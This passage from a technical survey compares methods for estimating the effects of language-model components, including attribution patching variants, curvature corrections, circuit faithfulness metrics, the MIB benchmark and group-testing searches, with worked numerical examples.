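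The explanation for this gain is less convincing than the gain itself. A flat stretch of the path wastes measurements when only a few are taken, but it causes no error in an exact integral, since the metric really does change little there. EAP-GP multiplies the average slope along its curved path by the straight-line difference between the two activations, and its update rule does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted value. Its scores are therefore a heuristic for finding circuits and would not approach the exact effects even with many steps. In some cases, using more than five steps made the circuits less faithful.

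### New rules for the backward pass

Other methods keep attribution patching's single backward pass but replace some of its derivatives. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the replacements from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output backward among the parts that produced it. RelP's score is the change in activation multiplied by the resulting coefficient instead of by the gradient.

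For example, the common activation function GELU outputs $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so its coefficient is the ratio of output to input. At $x = 1$ this ratio is 0.841, while the true slope is 1.083. A patch that moves $x$ from 1 to 0 changes the output by −0.841, which RelP predicts exactly and the gradient overestimates by 29%. For a patch that changes $x$ only slightly, the gradient would be more accurate.

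RelP also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, which removes one source of attribution patching's errors on the residual stream.

On 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched exact patching better than attribution patching did. The gains were largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956, with no additional passes. Scores that correlate highly with the exact effects may still be too large or too small overall.

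RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so it ignores every effect that passes through a query or key. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing the Name Movers' queries, and RelP cannot measure this path. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) raises this objection against an earlier method with the same rule.

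Their alternative, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), lets gradients pass through the attention weights but alters those gradients. It addresses a problem that arises when a head attends to several positions with similar information. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight of 0 and a value of 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores leaves the output at 1, because the softmax shifts the weight to the other position. The output falls only if both are removed. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

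The gradient shows the same insensitivity. If $s_j$ is the attention weight of position $j$, and $g_j$ is the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit. When all positions with large weights have similar values of $g$, the differences vanish, and only positions with tiny weights contribute.

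During the backward pass, GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature. It divides all attention scores by a number greater than one, here 2, which makes the weights more equal. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position has a weight of 0.009, and the product $s_j s_k$ that links it to the first position is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the product rises to 0.030. The dissimilar third position now counts for more, so the gradient of the first score no longer nearly vanishes.

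Like RelP, GIM holds the normalization factor constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues explain this with a query of $4x$ and a key of $5x$, whose product is $20x^2$. Moving $x$ from 3 to zero changes the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so halving corrects it. The correction depends on the patch being large, however. If $x$ moves only from 3 to 2.9, the product changes by 11.8 and the gradient estimate is 12, which halving reduces to 6. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for a single component, which may affect the query much more than the key.

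### A correction for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the quadratic term that attribution patching omits:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla f(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only its product with the patch, $H\delta$, hence the name Hessian-vector product (HVP). A first backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ is a single number, which a second backward pass differentiates to give $H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

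The correction works well for moderate patches but can fail for large ones. On the sigmoid path from 6 to −2, the second derivative at the start is −0.00245, so the added term is ½ × 64 × (−0.00245) = −0.079. This improves the estimate from −0.020 to −0.098, but the true change is −0.878, about nine times larger. The curve is so flat at 6 that neither its slope nor its curvature there predicts the steep section ahead. On a path from 2 to −6, the true change is also −0.878, and the plain gradient estimate of −0.840 is close. The correction changes this estimate to −3.40, which is impossible for a weight that must stay between 0 and 1.

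For such cases Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at the start of each, $a_k = a + k\delta/K$:

$$\hat{I}_{K} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla f(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad \big|I - \hat{I}_K\big| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6K^2}$$

The constant $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature changes along the path. The error of a step grows with the cube of its length, so splitting the path into $K$ equal steps makes the error of each step up to $K^3$ times smaller and the total error up to $K^2$ times smaller. On the original sigmoid path, four steps give −0.949 and eight give −0.894, which reduces the error from 0.071 to 0.015. The four midpoint gradients gave −0.890 without second derivatives. Their error also shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so most of the improvement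 on a large patch comes from using more than one point.

$L_3$ is not known in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path. The resulting one-step bound held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Because $L_3$ is estimated, the bound indicates the likely size of the error but is not guaranteed to hold.

They tested the method on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table again gives the average error for the top five heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric was the log-probability of the correct token. They replaced one word with a random token in the Greater-Than prompts, as in the factual ones.

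| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps per head | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
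| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, as on the sigmoid path from 2 to −6, and five steps reduced it to slightly below attribution patching's. The correction also helped with head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, whose effect attribution patching had badly underestimated. One step moved the head from 27th place to 12th, although the new estimate, 0.404, was still about half the true effect.

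Curvature does not seem to explain the errors that remain on factual recall. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps the error was still 63.91% in Pythia-410M. On IOI in the same model, the error rose from 17.26% to 18.47% when the number of steps increased from 10 to 35. Either the metric changes very abruptly between the sampled points, or the estimates differ from the measured effects for some reason other than the approximation.

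### The price of a selective correction

Zhang and Wang propose to correct only the components that need it. They divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}$$

A score near zero suggests that attribution patching is accurate, and a score near one means that curvature could change the estimate completely. The sigmoid path from 6 to −2 scores 4.0. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with scores of at least 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

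Using the score $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ to decide which components need the one-step correction saves less compute than it appears to, because the correction is half the score and can be added to the estimate as soon as the score is computed. The score can save compute when it is used to choose which components get several steps.

There is a similar difficulty with the cost of the correction itself. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step and ten for five steps. If each head really needed its own passes, exact patching would be faster, at one forward pass per head. The correction saves compute only if the same second backward pass serves all components, and they describe a batched calculation that does this. But when all the patches enter one product, the share that belongs to component $i$ is

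$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives that link components $i$ and $j$. The first term is the intended correction. The sum adds interactions with every other patch, which do not occur when a researcher patches component $i$ alone. A fast batched score and an accurate isolated one are therefore not the same quantity unless these interactions happen to be small.

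### Single effects and joint effects

Interactions add error to an estimate of one component's effect, but they matter for finding a circuit. GIM is the clearest example. In Zhang and Wang's tests of the most important heads, it was less accurate than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. (Across all heads in Pythia-410M, its error was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching.) Yet on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well circuits built from the top-ranked edges perform, Edin and colleagues report an average score of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, where higher is better.

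The example with two equivalent attention scores shows how both results can be true. Patching either score alone has no effect, so the correct single-component estimate for each is zero. GIM gives both a substantial score, which a test against individual patches counts as an error. A test of a circuit patches everything outside it at once. If the circuit omits both scores because each looked unimportant, the head's output collapses. GIM avoids this by estimating what would happen if the redundant parts changed together. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which stopping only one of two soldiers would not save the prisoner, but stopping both would.

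Zhang and Wang's five-step correction also improves circuits. Using exact corrections for one edge at a time, it scored higher than EAP-IG in five of the six benchmark settings they tested. But GIM's published scores are at least as high as the correction's in all six. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, GIM scored 2.47 and the correction scored 1.33. This comparison is approximate because the two papers report different scores for EAP in some settings. On the benchmark's other measure, however, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally well.

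The right estimate depends on which activations the intervention changes. GIM is based on the assumption that a patch always changes all the attention scores that can replace one another. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, since a patch in an early layer may reach only some of them, and the number of paths to check grows exponentially with depth. If a patch changes just one of the scores, the small ordinary gradient is correct and GIM overstates the effect.

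## Scoring a set of components

GIM outperformed EAP-IG in tests of whole circuits. The score in such a test depends on the circuit, but also on which values replace everything outside it, whether the researcher removes nodes or edges, and how the researcher averages the results.

### The faithfulness formula

Wang and colleagues divided the IOI circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gave 87%. Many later studies also subtract whatever remains when the model keeps nothing. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when the model keeps only the set $S$ and everything else takes replacement values. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

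$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, 0.5 with every component replaced, and 2.9 when only the circuit remains. Its faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

A circuit can score 0.5 without preferring either name, so the score is not the fraction of answers it gets right. If the corrupted prompts swap the two names, replacing every component may turn a logit difference of 3.5 into −3.5, and a circuit with a logit difference of zero then scores 0.5. The formula also becomes unstable when $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are close together, because it divides by the gap between them. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis that marks such scores as invalid.

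Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components, such as the Negative Name Movers, lower the correct answer's logit, so a circuit without them can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

### What replaces the removed parts

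Researchers mostly use three kinds of replacement value. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts, as Wang and colleagues did. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, as in activation patching. Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between prompts, whereas zero ablation also removes information that is the same in all prompts.

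*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that this difference can change which circuit is correct. It studies a small transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a readable program, using the compiler introduced in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

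ACDC's developers counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched with resample ablation, and this mismatch made their method and two others look inaccurate. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism for granted and studies what determines which name the model outputs.

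Miller and colleagues also rescored the IOI circuit with other methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and replacing activations at every token position gave lower scores than leaving intact the positions the circuit specifies. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Removing edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when the test kept only the circuit's edges and positions, which was the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Keeping a set of nodes also keeps every connection between them, so the extra connections must have lowered the logit difference overall.

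The effect can go the other way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when all outgoing edges of the selected nodes were kept than when only the edges the search had selected were kept.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, so an average can be close to 100% even when the scores on individual prompts are far above or below it.

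*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The table gives the normalized faithfulness of four IOI circuits under three ablations, and the share of the model's wrong answers that each circuit reproduces under mean ablation. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. The Edge Pruning method learns which edges to keep.

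| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduced more than 97% of the model's correct answers. Errors are rare on this task (225 in one set of 26,000 prompts), so missing most of them hardly affects an average. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, which makes their answers easier to flip. This explained part of the gap between correct answers and errors on some other tasks, but on IOI the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared prompts with similar certainty. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the handmade circuit raised the share of errors it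 reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The handmade circuit had therefore left out parts of the model that influence its answers.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark used to compare GIM and EAP-IG, fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its circuit track covers the models GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a harder set. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner that supplies the replacement activations. Leaderboard scores come from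 a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects absent from the public data.

The benchmark scores a method's whole ranking of components instead of a single circuit. It builds ten circuits from the top of the ranking, which contain 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and one dimension of a node's output vector counts as the corresponding fraction of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two summaries are

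$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. The benchmark approximates both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including parts that hurt performance.

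The next table shows some of the original CMD results. Node attribution patching ranks whole components, and the other methods rank edges.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC (harder set), Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

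EAP-IG did best on average across both summaries. Exact patching did best on IOI in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because exact patching is so slow, and that the separate effects of edges may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. Node rankings did badly, partly because each node uses up so many of the allowed edges.

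The results also depended on the replacement values used during the search. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it used activations from the corrupted prompts and 0.28 when it used means. The benchmark tests circuits with activations from the corrupted prompts, so a search that uses the same values has an advantage.

### Overshoot and large circuits

A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but many methods score higher. GIM's average of 2.13, for example, means that the faithfulness of its circuits, averaged over sizes, was more than twice that of an exact match. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, a very high score at one size can make up for poor scores at others. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticises CPR for this, although the paper's own method of learning which components to keep leads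 the benchmark with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Their other criticism also applies to CMD. Most of the ten circuits are small, but the area is measured on a linear scale, so the large ones dominate it. The circuit with half the edges has 40% of the total weight, while the six circuits with at most 5% of the edges have about 7% combined. Suppose a ranking recovers nothing with up to 2% of the edges and then matches the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CPR is 0.965 and its CMD is 0.034, almost the same CMD as EAP and EAP-IG have on IOI in GPT-2 small. Small differences between good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a ranking does on circuits small enough for a person to study.

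The same weighting gives a random ranking a CPR of about 0.25. Its circuits recover almost nothing with half the edges, but the last circuit contains the whole model, so it must score 1. The triangle under the straight line between these points has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The corresponding CMD is about 0.75, close to the random scores in the table.

Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which corrects both problems. Let $A(k)$ be the proportion of prompt pairs on which the circuit with $k$ components gives the correct answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. Compactness is the average of $A$ over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes $k_1, \dots, k_n$:

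$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\,\frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

On this scale, every doubling of the circuit's size counts equally. The range from 0.1% to 5% of the components makes up 57% of the total, compared with 5% on the linear scale. $A$ cannot exceed 1, so overshoot does not raise the score. The disadvantage is that $A$ does not measure the size of the logit difference, so a circuit with a small difference in favor of the right answer counts as much as one with a large difference.

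### Necessity and specificity

A circuit can be faithful even if the model does not need it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore also measure what happens when they replace the circuit and keep everything else. They call the result *kill*:

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(N \setminus C)$$

Here $N \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0. If the model needs both heads, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a kill of 1.

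Kill can also exceed 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on IOI by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the handmade circuit lowered it by at least 4.7.

A high kill may simply mean that the circuit contains components the model uses for everything. *Net* subtracts the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

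$$\text{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(C)\}$$

If a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 on three others, its net is 0.9 − (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Zero replaces −0.2 so that improving one task cannot offset damage to another. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads ranked highest by signed EAP-IG score had some of the highest kill scores on four of five tasks, but their net was negative on three because many of the same heads ranked highest for several tasks.

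Net depends on the choice of other tasks, so a low value does not always mean the circuit is inaccurate. One of the other tasks here is induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, and the IOI circuit contains Induction heads. If the model uses the same heads for both tasks, an accurate IOI circuit will have a lower Net because it includes them.

To summarize any of these measures over circuit sizes $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_J$, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use the circuit recognition score (CRS):

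$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $h$ is faithfulness, kill or net, and the weight $w_j$ is the spacing between sizes on a logarithmic scale. They compare two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovers nothing until about 1% of the components and later overshoots. The late ranking has the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the early one has the better CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

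The cap at 1 means that CRS neither rewards nor penalises overshoot, so CMD is still useful alongside it. On MIB's twelve combinations, Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits had a higher CRS for faithfulness than those of JuntaLearner, the method proposed in *Slaying the Hydra*. But their average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner, and was even higher than the 0.73 or so that random rankings of edges had scored. (The comparison with random rankings is rough, because the released circuits consist of whole components.)

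Each method does best on the measure closest to its training objective. Matryoshka Attribution is trained by replacing everything outside the circuit, as in a faithfulness test, and JuntaLearner is trained by replacing the circuit itself. In a separate comparison on 15 model-task combinations, Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness in eight, but JuntaLearner had higher kill in twelve and higher net in thirteen.

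### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges, up to 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained models. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, in which the model completes an acronym. Every circuit was the same size as one researchers had already found by hand for that task. They then compared pairs of different circuits that the same method had found for the same task.

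For each circuit, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence from the full model's output, where smaller is better. They measured behaviour on 100 other prompts as the proportion of answers that matched the full model's, including answers the full model got wrong. On Greater-Than, they instead measured behaviour as how often the circuit gave a valid later year. The "worse" circuit in a pair is the one with the lower behaviour score.

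With resample ablation for both measures, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Choosing at random would give about 50%, apart from ties, so faithfulness was informative but often ranked the two circuits in the wrong order.

Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the worse circuit matched the model on only one to two percentage points fewer answers, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a mistake. They tested each prompt with activations from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a difference of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these mistakes might disappear with more test prompts.

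The mistakes were more serious when the team changed the ablation used for the faithfulness score but kept resample ablation for the behaviour measure. Across all four methods, the rate of reversals rose from 18.0% with resample ablation to 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. In another experiment, the team made circuits by replacing parts of the handmade ones with other parts of the model. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit then scored higher under zero ablation in 53.4% of pairs, and that circuit did worse by an average of 25.5 points.

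Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the artificial inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it is replaced. A circuit may score well because it handles those inputs, rather than because it works as it does in the full model. To test this, they selected 100 reversals and restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values in both circuits. In 96 cases, restoring at least one of the sets of signals they tried reversed the ranking on both the original and new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 sets per case, and restored signals can supply information that a circuit would not compute itself.

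Like faithfulness, the behaviour measure is limited because it tests circuits with everything else replaced. Two circuits can give the same answers by different means. The study therefore shows that the two scores disagree about behaviour, but not which circuit is closer to the model's actual mechanism.

### Models with known circuits

Researchers can check a circuit directly only if they know the true one. Tracr compiles models with known circuits, but unlike trained models, these have mostly zero weights and activations and use only a small part of their capacity for the task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

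The training has three objectives. The network must give the right answer. Patching a variable in the program and the matching component in the network must produce the same output from both. Patching a component outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged. Without the third objective, components outside the circuit still affected the answer.

In tests on 16 of these models, ACDC found the true edges more accurately than EAP and about as accurately as EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in the trained models were very small, which may explain EAP's poor results.

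Even here, the true circuit depends on the type of intervention. Components outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation, but some had an effect under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also found that a circuit's listed edges can be too few to reproduce its behaviour. One circuit had 30 listed edges, but they needed 587 to match the outputs the model gives when it keeps all of the circuit's nodes.

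Compiled models are also easier to analyse than real ones because their components rarely interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 compiled Tracr programs from the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the model was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of separate changes usually add up. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts. A method that assumes additive effects can therefore do well on these programs and fail on a language model. The result does not cover the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained.

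MIB's results do not fully support Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method that fails on their simple models will not find faithful circuits in large ones. The benchmark includes a model trained in the same way to implement a known IOI circuit, and scores each method on it by the probability that the method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. EAP scored 0.73 and a random ranking 0.44. Exact edge patching scored only 0.28, yet it had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small.

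## Searching with a limited number of exact interventions

A researcher can run only a tiny fraction of the possible exact patches in a large model, so search methods choose which ones to run. Some start from an estimate that takes little compute, some test components in groups, and some use the result of each patch to choose the next.

### Checking a ranking from the top

The verification procedure of Kramár and colleagues runs exact patching on components one at a time, from the highest attribution-patching estimate to the lowest. Overestimating a component's effect therefore wastes only one forward pass, but underestimating it can add many more. For example, if the component with the fifth-largest effect is ranked 40,000th by the estimates, finding the true top five takes 40,000 passes.

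Kramár and colleagues therefore compare search methods by the total number of forward passes, including those used for the estimates, needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would need only $K$ passes. They could calculate this total because they had measured the true effects. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether an untested component further down the list also has a large effect.

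### Testing components in groups

A researcher can also patch many components at once. Group tests rely on approximate additivity, which means that the effect of patching a set $\eta$ is close to the sum of its members' separate effects:

$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n)$$

The simplest version assigns components at random to fixed blocks and patches each block as a whole. The researcher then patches the members one at a time, starting with the block that had the largest effect. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 components matter and the others have no effect. Blocks of 100 require 100 block tests. The important components are in at most ten blocks, so testing every member of those blocks takes at most 1,000 more patches, for a total of 1,100. Blocks of 32 would need at most 633. Even smaller blocks would require fewer tests within blocks but more tests of whole blocks.

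A hierarchical search avoids having to choose one block size. It starts with large blocks, then repeatedly splits the block with the largest effect and tests its parts. If only one of $N$ components matters and each block is split into $B$ parts, finding it takes about $B \log_B N$ tests. This number is smallest when $B$ is close to 2.7, so Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. Finding one important component among 10,000 then takes 27 tests, and finding ten takes at most 219.

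Random subsets work differently. Each test includes every component independently with a small probability $p$, and the estimate for component $n$ is the difference between two averages:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \bar{I}_{\,n \in \eta} - \bar{I}_{\,n \notin \eta}$$

The first is the average effect of the subsets that contain $n$, and the second is that of the subsets without it. Every test therefore provides some information about every component. Each test can also use a different prompt pair, whereas a block search has to start again for every pair.

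These savings shrink or disappear when effects are not additive. Even when they are, positive and negative effects in the same block can cancel, and a hundred components with effects of 0.01 each can look like one important component. If two heads are redundant, so that each can replace the other, patching has an effect only when it includes both, and they have only about a 1% chance of sharing one of the 100 blocks in the example. Even if they share a block and it shows a large effect, the researcher then patches its members separately and finds no effect from either head.

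For random subsets, Kramár and colleagues calculated the error from interactions between pairs of components. If $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the interaction between $n$ and $n'$, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and interactions that sum to −2, the estimate is too low by 0.02. A smaller $p$ reduces this error, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the averages need more tests to become stable. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently performed worse.

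### A comparison on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues compared these methods on four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They searched for important neurons and attention activations on single prompt pairs, on 120 IOI pairs, and on 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". The group tests needed fewer passes than patching in random order to find the important components, but attribution patching followed by verification needed fewer still. AtP\*, which corrects for saturated attention and cancellation, reduced the number further, although the reduction did not always justify its extra backward passes.

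Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so its advantage did not depend on carefully matched prompts. The search became much easier when it was allowed to miss 10% of the top components, because finding a small minority of badly underestimated components took most of the remaining exact interventions.

Gradients are less reliable for large components, such as whole layers. If patching each of these components takes too long, Kramár and colleagues suggest testing them in groups. They recommend blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs, but they did not test these methods on such large components.

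### A bound on missed effects

Random subsets have a second use, which is to check what verification may have missed. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the highest AtP\* estimates, 1,024 in their examples, and ask how large an effect any of the others could still have. For each remaining component and a proposed limit $\theta$, they calculate

$$t = \frac{\theta - \big|\bar{I}_{\,n \in \eta} - \bar{I}_{\,n \notin \eta}\big|}{s}$$

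where $s$ is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. A high $t$ is evidence that the component's true effect is smaller than $\theta$. If the difference is 0.01 and its standard error is also 0.01, then with many samples the 99% limit is about 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.033. The bound for the whole group is the highest limit of any component in it.

In one experiment, this check found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where no large effect was missing, the bound kept falling as the sample grew. With many prompt pairs, the check takes much less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

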